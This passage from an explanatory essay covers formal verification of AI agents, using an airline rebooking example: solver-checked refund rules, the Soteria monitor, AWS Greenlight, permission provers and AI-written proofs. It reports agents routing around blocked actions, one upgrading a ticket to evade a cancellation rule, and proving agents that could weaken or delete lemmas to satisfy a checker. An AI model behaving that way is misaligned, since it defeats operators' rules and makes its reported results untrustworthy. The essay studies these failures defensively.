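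The airline would have more trouble choosing the default. Suppose the agent gets the passenger to Lisbon at 11 p.m. instead of 8 p.m. This harms her if the default is the arrival time on her ticket, and helps her if the default is a night on the airport floor. A formal definition makes the comparison precise, but someone still has to decide what she was entitled to.

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm can be complete if harm is defined outside the specification. Young restates the argument as an inequality in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025). Let O be the truth about whether something is harmful and I the specification. H(O), the entropy of O, measures how uncertain the truth is before anyone consults the specification. I(O;I), their mutual information, measures how much of that uncertainty the specification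 removes. Young's theorem is that

I(O;I) < H(O)

for any external concept that is ambiguous or depends on context, however much data a system learns from.

The conclusion is plausible, but anyone who rejects the theorem's main assumption has no reason to accept the theorem. Young assumes that harm always keeps some meaning that no specification contains. This rules out a case that information theory allows, in which the two sides are equal because the specification settles every case. For example, if "harm" just meant a refund above €300, a one-line rule would capture it completely. The assumption is reasonable for harm in general, and Young points out that medicine has not fully specified harm after millennia of effort.

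An incomplete specification also isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may err only by refusing some good actions. Suppose one rebooking in ten harms the passenger, so that H(O) is 0.47 bits, and let I be a rule's verdict on each rebooking. A rule that blocks 80% of the harmful rebookings and none of the harmless ones removes 0.33 bits, or 70% of the uncertainty. A stricter rule that blocks every harmful rebooking and an equal number of harmless ones removes only 0.27 bits, or 57%. Young suggests measuring the quality of alignment by the percentage of uncertainty removed, but here the rule that lets no harm through gets the lower score.

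The most practical reply is that narrow rules don't need a general definition of harm. A programmer can enforce a refund limit without defining what makes a refund harmful. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* concludes that simple rules can enforce many of the checkable requirements stated in agent benchmarks without making the agents less useful. It adds that most benchmarks state no such requirements, and that some requirements still need a model's judgement. Young's own remedy is also narrow, using hardware to limit a robot's speed, force and reach whatever its software does.

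This reply works for the rules on the list. It supports the claim that the agent never refunds more than €300, but not the broader claim that the agent is harmless. Young's argument is a good reason to distrust anyone who uses a proof to make the broader claim.

### Who should choose

Doshi and colleagues expect developers to match an agent's rules to the risks they are prepared to accept. This is a problem when those risks fall on other people, such as passengers stranded overnight by an airline agent's mistake.

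People also disagree about which losses belong on the list. According to *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025), safety engineers have traditionally aimed to reduce physical harm to people, property and the environment to an acceptable level, while governments and researchers now want AI safety to cover systemic harms too. Suppose the airline's document check wrongly rejects some countries' passports more often than others'. Nobody is injured, but the same nationalities wait longest at the desk after every storm. Engineers can measure the difference, but they have no special authority to decide whether it is acceptable.

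The law should settle part of this. In the EU, a passenger whose flight is cancelled already has the right to choose between a refund and another route, which gives the airline a default it did not pick. The passenger can settle other parts, such as whether she would accept a night in Madrid.

The acceptable level of risk should be a number that people outside the airline can see. If 20,000 of the day's 100,000 booking changes cross a border and the document check wrongly clears one passenger in 10,000, staff will turn away two people a day. Having clerks spend 30 seconds on each of those changes would take about 21 shifts a day. The airline saves those wages, but the passengers are the ones turned away, so the airline should not be the only judge of whether two a day is acceptable. A regulator or a passengers' organisation should be able to object to the figure.

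A language model can help draft such rules, as GPT-5.2 did with the 88 hospital rules. But a named person at the airline should read every rule before the software enforces it, and be able to explain to a stranded passenger why it exists.

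## Proving that an agent's plans and tool calls obey the rules

Once the airline has written its rules as formulas, software can search for a sequence of tool calls that breaks one. Engineers usually use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that takes a list of conditions and looks for values that meet all of them. They give it a description of what the agent can do and the condition that the rule is broken. Any solution is a counterexample, a specific case in which the agent can break the rule.

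A solver fixes one choice, such as whether the agent issues a voucher, and works out what follows. If two conditions then contradict each other, it records why and skips every other case that would fail for the same reason. For sums of money, it combines inequalities, so a few steps can cover every possible amount.

If the solver shows that no solution exists, the rule holds in every case the description covers. The solver sometimes runs out of time, which proves nothing. A search limited to sequences of five tool calls can't show that the rule holds for longer ones. A counterexample can be a false alarm, for instance if the description allows a refund on a used ticket but the real reservation system would reject it.

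### A refund and a voucher

Suppose the passenger's ticket to Lisbon cost €400, and the airline's rule is that total compensation must not exceed the fare. To enforce it, a programmer caps a refund at €400 (in place of the €300 limit used so far) and a voucher at €400. If r is the refund and v the voucher, the solver receives:

0 ≤ r ≤ 400, 0 ≤ v ≤ 400, r + v > 400

The first two conditions describe what the permission check allows, and the third is the opposite of the rule. The values r = 300 and v = 300 meet all three, which gives this counterexample:

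| Tool call | Check | Result | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refund(K7QX2M, 300)` | 300 ≤ 400 | Allowed | €300 |
| `voucher(K7QX2M, 300)` | 300 ≤ 400 | Allowed | €600 |

Both checks work as designed, but the airline still pays €200 more than the fare. Testing refunds and vouchers separately would never reveal this.

Lowering both caps to €200 would remove the counterexample, but then the airline could never refund a full fare. A better repair is to store the total already paid on the booking, t, and allow a new payment x only if t + x ≤ 400. The solver now looks for one payment that takes the total from within the limit to above it:

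0 ≤ t ≤ 400, x ≥ 0, t + x ≤ 400, t + x > 400

The last two conditions contradict each other, so no such payment exists. Since t starts at 0 and no single payment can push it past 400, t never exceeds 400, however many payments are made. After the €300 refund, the check blocks the €300 voucher but would allow one of up to €100.

This proof assumes payments happen one at a time. If the harness sends the refund and the voucher at the same moment, both checks may read t as 0 and both payments may go through. The software therefore has to check and update the total in one indivisible step. It also has to count payments made elsewhere, such as a voucher a clerk hands out at the desk.

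With Cedar, the harness would have to supply t with each request. AWS has since introduced Dogwood, an open-source policy language for rules about sequences of actions, according to AInauten's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*.

### Before, during and after execution

A correct running total can still leave the passenger worse off. Suppose the agent gives her a €300 voucher, which she spends on a hotel, and she then asks for a full refund because there is no seat to Lisbon. The check blocks the refund because only €100 remains, so she can't get her money back even though the agent has broken no rule.

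Checking the whole plan before execution could reveal the problem before the voucher is issued. It can also show that every route through the plan includes a required later step, such as a confirmation email. However, the check requires a plan and an accurate description of each tool, and the agent may not follow the plan.

Checking each call during execution works with or without a plan, and uses real bookings and prices instead of predictions. Dantas and colleagues call this the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, and cite a study of household agents in which it cut unsafe actions by 65.37%. They also say its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences of steps. By the time the check blocks a call, earlier calls may already have ruled out the good options.

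Checking afterwards can reveal that the agent never sent a confirmation email, or that the payment system reported a refund as complete but never paid it. This is too late to prevent the errors, but the airline can still correct them.

### How Soteria works

A system called Soteria combines all three. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, tested it partly on airline bookings, so its steps are easy to follow in the running example:

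1. **People approve the rules.** A language model turns the written policy and the descriptions of the tools into formulas. It also writes a contract for each tool, stating which inputs the tool accepts and what its result guarantees. People check the formulas against the policy clause by clause and add missing ones. This took a few hours for each benchmark.
2. **A language model writes a plan.** The plan is a flowchart with branches, such as "if the passenger booked within 24 hours, cancel; otherwise refuse". The model can assemble it from ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds.
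3. **A verifier checks the plan.** The verifier, Dafny, uses a solver to look for a tool call with unacceptable inputs, a point where the plan gets stuck, and a path that breaks a rule.
4. **The model repairs the plan.** It receives the errors and tries again, up to eight times in the main tests. If no plan passes every check, Soteria uses the best partly verified one.
5. **A monitor checks each call.** The agent sees the remaining steps of the plan but can depart from them. The monitor compares each proposed call with the record of earlier calls and blocks any that would break a rule. The agent can then use the plan to find another way forward.
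6. **Software checks the results.** If a tool returns something its contract rules out, the run stops, because the proof relied on that contract. At the end of the task, Soteria checks whether any required action is missing.

In one example, the policy allows a cancellation only if the passenger has not flown any part of the trip. A plan looks up the booking, checks its age and cancels it, but never checks whether any part has been flown. Dafny finds the path that leads to the cancellation without that check, and Soteria rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool.

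He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, in which a language model plays the customer, and on 43 longer tasks from Toolathlon, mostly involving files and documents. They compared it with an agent that had the policy only in its prompt; with NeMo Guardrails, which has a language model judge each action; and with AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which check written rules during execution. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule.

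| Model | Airline: best rival / Soteria | Retail: best rival / Soteria | Toolathlon: best rival / Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% / 60.0% | 20.2% / 35.1% | 2.3% / 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% / 62.0% | 38.6% / 45.6% | 2.3% / 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% / 70.0% | 31.6% / 56.1% | 4.7% / 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% / 88.0% | 46.5% / 90.4% | 11.6% / 18.6% |

Across these 12 comparisons, Soteria succeeded on an average of 46.9% of tasks and the best rival on 27.5%, which gives the paper's figure of 1.7 times. Soteria broke no rules in any comparison, while the best rival result was 93% of tasks without a violation.

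Some of the gain has little to do with safety. On the retail tasks, Opus 4.6 without a guardrail often collected everything it needed and then handed the customer to a human, which the benchmark counts as a failure. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. Soteria's plan specified which change to make, which is useful, though a company may sometimes prefer the handover.

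Soteria also costs more in conversations, because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. With Opus 4.6, an airline task cost an average of about 80 cents under Soteria and 32 cents without a guardrail. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria cost less than half as much as the unguarded agent.

### What counts as a violation

He and colleagues counted violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforces (24 formulas for the airline, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon). A monitor that blocks every call that would break a formula should produce a count of zero, or close to it. The result is therefore good evidence that the monitor works, but much weaker evidence that the agents did nothing the airline would object to.

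In one test, a customer wanted an unguarded agent to cancel two bookings. The policy allows cancellation of business-class tickets, and the agent upgraded one booking to business class and then cancelled it. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, and say that Soteria would have blocked the cancellation because the agent never checked for flown segments. But their formula for cancellations accepts any booking that an earlier lookup shows as business class, and their formulas for changes allow upgrades. An agent that upgraded the ticket, looked it up again and checked for flown segments would apparently pass, despite using the same workaround.

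Other formulas are weak. One of Toolathlon's email rules requires a subject line and an address containing "@", so a message to the wrong person complies. The formulas also cover only rules that software can check from the record of tool calls. If the agent tells a passenger she has no right to a refund and makes no tool call, the monitor has nothing to check.

He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added others while they were auditing the results. An airline should do the same, but the final formulas partly reflect mistakes found in these particular tasks, so new tasks would probably expose more gaps. The proof about a plan also assumes that each tool's contract is accurate, so a waiting-list place reported as "confirmed" could still go undetected.

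### The verifier tax

An agent can be of little use even when software blocks nearly all of its unsafe actions. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark that He and colleagues used. Software blocked 94% of the agents' unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The survey calls this loss the "verifier tax".

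It attributes this to agents finding other unsafe routes, much like the airline's agent marking a passenger as a no-show. Each attempt is also another chance to get past a check that misses 6% of unsafe actions. If the misses were independent, an agent that made ten unsafe attempts in one task would get at least one through about 46% of the time. If the check stopped all ten, the agent would complete no unsafe action but quite possibly wouldn't finish the task.

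Soteria is designed to avoid both problems. Its monitor applies the formulas to every call, and its plan gives a blocked agent a permitted next step. Its success rates on the airline and retail tasks range from 35% to 90%, far above the 5% result. Both results count a task as successful only if it is correct and free of violations, but they are not directly comparable because the models, rules and tasks differ.

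In He and colleagues' tests, guardrails also lowered task success in some cases, but less severely. On the retail tasks, Opus 4.6 succeeded 46.5% of the time with no guardrail, and between 29.8% and 38.6% with the three rival guardrails. On the airline tasks, however, AgentSpec raised GPT-5.4-mini's success from 34% to 50%. Whether a check helps or hurts seems to depend on the agent and the task. On Toolathlon, 10 of the 12 combinations of rival guardrail and model scored below 5%, but most of that failure came from the difficulty of the tasks, since the unguarded agents scored only 2.3% to 11.6%.

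Soteria also reduces the number of tasks completed on Toolathlon. Without a guardrail, Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks, five of them without a violation. With Soteria, it completed eight, all without a violation. An airline should accept that trade for refunds, but it is less clearly worthwhile where the broken rule was that the agent must reread a file after saving it.

It is also unclear how much of Soteria's success comes from proving things about plans. On the airline tasks, He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time. Verification raised the share of tasks without a violation only from 74% to 80% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 54% to 56% for Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the monitor last raised both shares to 100%, and raised the success rate from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini. They did not test the monitor without a verified plan, which would show how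 much the proof contributes.

In a repeat with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria had three attempts at each plan instead of eight. Over five runs, it averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec averaged 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance, although AgentSpec still averaged more than four violations per run. Soteria provides good evidence that an agent can obey its rules and still finish its work, at least where the work follows standard procedures, but much less complete evidence that verified plans are the reason.

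The evidence for the verifier tax comes from one study. Dantas and colleagues rate its risk of bias as moderate because they consider its method clear but its benchmark narrow, and nobody has independently repeated it. They also grade the field's nine principal claims with GRADE, a scheme from medicine for rating the certainty of evidence. Seven of the nine get the lowest grade, "Very Low", meaning further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. An airline should therefore take the mechanism seriously, because a blocked agent could plausibly try another route, but should not expect a 5% success rate. It can measure its own rate by running the agent on the same simulated bookings with and without the check.

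### AWS Greenlight

AWS launched Greenlight as a preview in December 2026 to sell this kind of checking to companies. AWS has long used similar methods on its own systems. Its *Prove it part 1* describes Zelkova, an engine that uses SMT solving to verify policies about who can access data and other resources in the AWS cloud.

Greenlight also resembles a service that AWS introduced a year earlier. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) describes a gateway that intercepts every tool call and a feature that converts plain-language rules into Cedar. AWS says the service uses automated reasoning to flag rules that are too permissive or too restrictive, or that contain conditions that can never be met.

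In Greenlight, a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls, and people approve them. Its mathematical model covers those rules and the calls the agent could make. As Help Net Security reports, Greenlight then looks for conflicting rules and for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. While the agent runs, Greenlight blocks every tool and network destination that nobody has allowed, and any call that breaks an approved rule.

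Finding conflicts between rules could be valuable by itself. Suppose the finance department requires a manager's approval for hotel bills above €300, while customer services promises every stranded passenger a room within two hours. On a night when every room costs €450 and no manager is on duty, the agent can't comply with both. It is much better to find this conflict with a solver months beforehand than to discover it when 180 passengers are stranded. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* points out that people still have to decide how to resolve such conflicts.

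AWS has made both stronger and weaker claims about this guarantee. In the keynote, Matt Garman claimed that mathematical logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. AWS said in its launch post that Greenlight's accuracy means agents "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks", as quoted in TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'*. But Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, told Computertrends that the proof applies only to the policies and system the customer has specified and modelled. He called Greenlight one tool among several and said there was no miracle solution for AI safety. He similarly told Fortune that Greenlight checks all combinations of actions within a specified model, according to UA.News' *AWS launches Greenlight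 service for controlling AI agents*.

Garman's claim about broken rules is compatible with Bice's account if "rule" means the approved formula and the enforcing software works correctly. Garman's claim about misinterpretation is incompatible with that account because a language model drafts the formulas and, according to TecnoAndroid's *Amazon Web Services, agenti IA affidabili solo nel 35% dei casi*, the proof covers the translated rule but not the accuracy of the translation.

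Bice's example has the same weakness. He told Computertrends that an airline could tell an AI never to leave a passenger stranded, and that this would be a rule, not an instruction. Someone first has to define "stranded", and software that blocks tool calls can't find the passenger a seat. In a launch example described by TecnoAndroid, a family of four with a baby needs to change flights and sit together. Greenlight could block a booking that separates them, but it can't make four adjacent seats available.

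The keynote also shifted from how reliably an agent works to whether it obeys the rules. Garman began with the chance that an agent gets through 1,000 steps without error, but a guarantee that it breaks no specified rule does not show how often it will complete its task. With Soteria, Opus 4.6 broke no formula on any task, yet it still failed 12% of the airline tasks and 81% of those from Toolathlon. Bice calculated that a 1% error rate on 100,000 booking changes a day could strand 1,000 passengers. Greenlight could prevent the errors that involve a forbidden call, but not those in which the agent follows the rules and still books a passenger on an impossible connection.

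Delta may provide better evidence. TecnoAndroid reports that Delta is already testing Greenlight on rebookings, while Help Net Security describes only plans to use it. A count of passengers stranded with and without the service would be better evidence than the proof or the keynote.

### Checking a change of permissions

Solvers are particularly well suited to the narrower job of checking what a proposed change to an agent's permissions would newly allow. NVIDIA offers a policy prover for this in OpenShell, its software for running agents in sandboxes. NVIDIA says the prover models the permissions mathematically, including any access that outside services contribute, and compares them with a boundary set by the operator. It either establishes that the permissions stay within the boundary or identifies a specific action that exceeds it.

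In solver terms, the prover needs an action a for which

New(a) and not Boundary(a)

where New covers everything the changed permissions would allow, and Boundary everything the operator is willing to allow. If no such action exists, the change is within bounds.

Suppose a clerk asks to give the airline's agent access to a translation website. The agent can already read passport scans, and the new permission would let it send any data, including those scans, to the site. If the operator's boundary requires passport scans to stay on the airline's systems, the prover can report this combination of permissions as a violation. The duty manager could then approve a narrower permission that lets the agent send only the text of messages. Development notes for OpenShell describe an early version of the prover, built on the solver Z3, that checks for such leaks, for ways around limits on writing data,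 and for chains in which one program gains extra powers by using another.

This is easier than proving something about a plan, because permissions are already machine-readable. Nobody has to predict what the language model will do, since the prover can assume that the agent might do anything its permissions allow. That assumption also covers an agent that an attacker has taken over. According to NVIDIA's description, however, the result applies only to modelled permissions, so an old proof could become out of date if a service starts accepting file uploads without notice. The airline should rerun the check whenever a connected service changes and whenever someone asks for more access.

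NVIDIA presents the results as evidence that people and AI systems can use when they review changes. A duty manager probably can't work out what 200 lines of permissions allow together, but she can decide whether the agent should be able to send a passport scan to a translation website.

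## Proofs about code and about the neural network

A rule that payments never exceed the fare protects the airline only if the program that enforces it works. That program runs on an operating system, and a compiler has turned it into machine instructions, so a mistake in any of the three could let an overpayment through. People have proved programs of all three kinds correct, and AI systems now write many such proofs. Proving anything useful about a language model has been far harder.

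### Proof-carrying code

Suppose the agent writes a program to sort the night's rebooking queue. The airline has no reason to trust this program, because a malicious email may have influenced the agent while it was writing. Proof-carrying code is a way to run it safely anyway. George Necula proposed the idea in the 1990s, and Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, define it as software that carries a formal proof that it meets certain specifications. At the airline it would work as follows:

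1. The airline publishes a policy, for example that the program may read only the queue file and may not open a network connection.
2. The agent supplies the program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The airline's software examines the program and works out which formula must be true for it to obey the policy.
4. A proof checker confirms that every step of the proof is valid and that it ends in that formula. If the check fails, the program doesn't run.

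The third step prevents cheating. If somebody alters the program afterwards, the formula usually changes and the old proof no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the altered program also obeys the policy. The airline therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the program or why. With a digital signature, the airline would know who wrote the program but not what it does.

Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking one is quick. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker that is 300 lines of Python. We also have to trust the software that works out the formula to be proved, and the policy has to be the right one. A program could obey a policy about files and networks and still put every wheelchair user at the back of the queue.

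### What it took to verify seL4 and CompCert

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009, a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that its C code does exactly what its specification says. The research group Trustworthy Systems reports that the proof covered 7,500 lines of C and took about 200,000 lines, or roughly 27 lines of proof for each line of code. Designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years in total.

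Much of that time went into new research and tools. In slides from 2009, NICTA, the institute where the team worked, estimated that doing it again would take six person-years, compared with four to six for a kernel built in the traditional way. NICTA was promoting its own method, so the comparison may be too favorable.

Later proofs showed that seL4 also protects confidentiality and integrity, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026). On such a kernel, the agent's programs could not read a stored password without permission, but the proofs would not help if an administrator gave them permission by mistake.

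The trusted base has shrunk but still includes some code and hardware. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that users no longer have to trust the compiler or linker, because the proofs now reach the machine code. They still have to trust the handwritten assembly code, the boot code and the code that manages the processor's caches. The seL4 project also lists the hardware and direct memory access among its assumptions. Direct memory access lets a device read or write memory without going through the processor. A forum answer in *Which code is verified?* points out that some start-up code passes through the verification tools although nobody has proved anything about it.

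Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists two larger gaps as work in progress: the version of seL4 for multicore processors, and timing channels, which let one program learn another's secrets from how long operations take.

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote and verified with the proof assistant Coq. They proved that the compiled program behaves as its C source specifies, provided that the source has a defined meaning. By Leroy's 2009 account, this took about 42,000 lines of Coq and three person-years. Users still have to trust the assembler and linker, the formal descriptions of C and of the processor, and the tool that turns the Coq code into a working compiler. They also have to get their own program right, because CompCert will preserve a wrong limit in a permission check.

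Independent testing provides good evidence that the proof made a difference. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues fed randomly generated programs to a range of compilers and found errors in every one. CompCert's errors were in parts the proof did not cover. About six processor-years of testing found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code.

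### Where verified systems fail

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three formally verified systems that each run on several computers at once. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the operating system and network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

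At the airline, a verified check might keep a correct count of held seats and save it to disk. If the disk fills up and the software that saves the count ignores the error, the check will load an old count when it restarts and allow too many holds. The proof holds only if whatever the check saved is still there. Engineers should therefore focus their testing on a proof's assumptions, especially where verified code interacts with other software.

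### AI systems that write proofs

At 25 person-years for every 7,500 lines of code, hardly anyone would verify an airline's software. AI systems could change this by writing the proofs, and sometimes the programs too. They mostly use Dafny, Verus and Lean. In Dafny and Verus, the author writes the program with its specification and some hints, and a solver fills in the rest of the proof. Verus works on programs in Rust, a language widely used for systems software. In Lean, the author builds an explicit proof, which a small program called the kernel checks. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) recommends Lean partly because its trusted kernel is small.

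In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. Each model usually had five attempts per task.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

These tasks typically needed fewer than 100 lines of code. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications poorly translated from another language.

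The Lean figure is now a badly outdated measure of how well AI can prove things. On VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks, the best model in the original 2025 study proved only 4.9%. By October 2026, the EasyProver system had settled all 189. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) report both figures in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*. They built EasyProver around Anthropic's Fable 5 with no extra training. It starts many copies of the model, which try different approaches and pass useful results back. It also settled 597 of 600 tasks in NTP4VC, a set drawn from industrial software.

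"Settled" means that EasyProver either proved or disproved the statement. EasyProver received the program, whereas the models in the 2025 vericoding test had to write their own, so the two tests involved different tasks.

EasyProver did much worse on harder tasks. Ganguly and colleagues had an AI system write Rust solutions to programming puzzles, translated them into Lean, and had another agent write statements about them. Given 30 minutes for each statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of the 2,000. It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts. Real code has details that a textbook algorithm lacks. For example, if a program stores the night's refunds in cents as an unsigned 32-bit number, it cannot record more than about €43 million, and a proof has to show that the total never exceeds that limit.

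AI can also write proofs that used to need specialists. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) removed the proofs from Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Claude Opus 4.7 then proved all 4,257 lemmas in the library's four core modules, with up to 30 retries for each and no expert help. It also proved 72 lemmas in Lean that nobody had proved there before, though Coq proofs of the same material existed.

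This is remarkable progress. Only a few months earlier, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation* had reported that two reasoning models could not prove a sample theorem from seL4, even after several rounds of error messages. But people had already done much of the work by choosing the definitions, stating every lemma and putting the lemmas in a useful order. Verifying new software means doing all of this from scratch. Claude may also have seen some of the original proofs in training, because they are public.

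### What the checker accepted

A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but an agent may have proved the wrong thing. Kan and colleagues warn that an agent with free access to the file can satisfy the checker by deleting or weakening the lemma it was supposed to prove. Their software therefore checks that each lemma is still there and unchanged. EasyProver locks the statement before the search for a proof begins.

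Another problem arises when the agent writes the specification too. In Dafny, a programmer could state the rule on payments like this:

`ensures allowed ==> total + x <= fare`

This line means that if the check allows a payment x, the new total must not exceed the fare. Without the line, Dafny can accept a check that allows every payment, because it doesn't have to prove anything about the total. A check that refuses every payment will pass even when the line is included.

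Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often this matters. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method for writing Python programs by way of Dafny. On a standard set of programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line at all, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. The 1.9% figure slightly exaggerates the problem, because a useful rule can be written directly in the `ensures` line. The 94.7% figure is more serious, because for those programs Dafny had checked such things as whether loops finish, but not whether the answers were right.

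Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every program to refer to a specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of problems and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Dafny had accepted the proofs, so the most likely cause is a specification that missed part of the problem, though an error in the tools or tests is also possible.

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, nikomatsakis (2026), a programmer at Amazon, expects people to leave even this to agents because writing precise formulas is tedious. He adds that some requirements can't be written as formulas, such as displaying a warning "in a prominent fashion", and that people won't wait for a proof that costs more than the mistake it prevents. A named member of staff can read the one line of Dafny for the airline's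 payment check, but reading the specification of an entire reservation system would be a much bigger job.

### Proving correctness and finding bugs

One failing input is enough to show that a program has a bug, but a proof that it has none must cover every input. If an AI system spends a week looking for bugs in the airline's permission check and finds none, that is some evidence that the check is safe, but not a proof.

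A failed proof doesn't establish that the code has a bug. EasyProver left 943 of its harder statements unsettled. Some may be false and others may be true but hard to prove, and the failed attempts don't show which. Attackers have the easier task because they need to find only one bug.

Still, trying to prove a program correct is a very good way to find bugs. According to NICTA's slides, testing found 16 bugs in seL4, while verification found 160 in the C code and about 300 more in the design and specification. The person writing the proof has to explain why each step works, and gets stuck at any step that doesn't. Testing against the specification would have missed some of those 300 bugs, because it assumes the specification is correct.

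### Rice's theorem

Some critics say that mathematics rules out proofs of AI safety. They usually cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It applies to any property that concerns what programs do and that some programs have and others don't, such as "never pays a refund above €300". No procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

The proof uses Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it finishes. Suppose a procedure D could decide some property for all programs, and suppose a program that runs forever and does nothing lacks that property. (If it has the property, the same argument works with the opposite property.) Some other program, B, must have the property.

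For any program P, we can build a program Q that first runs P in isolation, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like B. If P finishes, Q does what B does and so has the property. If P never finishes, Q does nothing forever and so lacks it. D's output on Q would therefore show whether P finishes. No procedure can determine this for every P, so D cannot exist.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the same idea to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They imagine software that examines an AI system, predicts whether it will harm people, and stops it if so. They prove that no such software can always be right. Like Nayebi's result on corrigibility, their proof uses a program that does harm only if some other program finishes.

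Steve Omohundro answers such arguments by saying that nobody has to verify arbitrary software, because people can design systems that can be verified. He is right, as the airline's permission check shows. Suppose the agent writes a program that runs a calculation and then cancels the passenger's seat. It may be impossible to predict whether the calculation will ever finish. But if the check blocks every cancellation until the passenger has a usable replacement, she keeps her seat until then whether or not the calculation finishes.

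Rice's theorem rules out an inspector that gives a correct verdict on every program. It still allows proofs about particular programs, and inspectors that sometimes answer "don't know". Proof-carrying code works this way. If the agent can't supply a proof, the airline refuses the program, so some harmless programs never run.

The theorem also doesn't apply to one pass through a neural network, because a pass is a fixed amount of arithmetic and always finishes. Somebody could in principle try every possible input, but there are far too many to do this in practice, which raises a different objection.

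### The complexity objection

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims that checking whether an AI system is safe is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, one counterexample, such as an input that leads to harm, proves that the answer is no, but there may be no short proof that the answer is yes. coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP. No known method solves all of them quickly, and the time needed can double with each extra yes-or-no input.

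This concerns the worst case. Problems of the kind given to the solver that checked refunds and vouchers can also be extremely hard in the worst case, but it settled that check in a few steps. Designers can favour systems that are easy to check. Yao instead assumes that the system is flexible enough to compute any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs, and that a check must cover every input.

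Yao says that the result still holds if some error is allowed, but his definition of safety with a tolerance ε is as strict as perfect safety. It requires every input to be safe, along with every input within a distance ε of it, and the first requirement already covers all inputs. If ε meant a small share of harmful inputs, random testing would often be enough. About 3,000 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that fewer than one input in 1,000 is harmful, provided that the tests resemble real use. Showing the same for one in a billion would take about three billion tests, a difficulty separate from the one Yao describes.

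Yao also argues that safe systems have "measure zero", meaning that a system picked at random would almost never be safe. But engineers don't pick systems at random. A programmer can quickly write a program that caps refunds at exactly €300, even though almost no random program would do this.

A more basic problem is that Yao measures harm from the system's output alone. If software could compute that measure quickly, it could replace every harmful output with a refusal, and nobody would need to verify the AI system. Yao would reply that nobody can write the measure down, because harm depends on countless details of context. He may well be right, but harm would then be hard to specify however fast computers are. The June 2025 paper also describes a machine-checked version of its main theorems as unfinished.

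### Proving a bound on a tiny network

People can prove things about a neural network directly, by following ranges of values through it. Consider a network that suggests a refund from two inputs, each between 0 and 1: how long the passenger has waited (a) and how much of her trip she has missed (b). It has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a − b)

refund = 100h₁ + 100h₂

The airline wants to prove that the refund never exceeds €300. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with its lowest and highest possible values. Since a and b are between 0 and 1, a + b is between 0 and 2, and so is h₁. The difference a − b is between −1 and 1, so h₂ is between 0 and 1. The refund is therefore at most 100 × 2 + 100 × 1 = 300 for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

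Now suppose the limit is €250. The same method can't prove this, because it adds the highest h₁ to the highest h₂. They can't occur together, since h₁ is highest when b is 1 and h₂ is highest when b is 0. The solution is to split the range of b:

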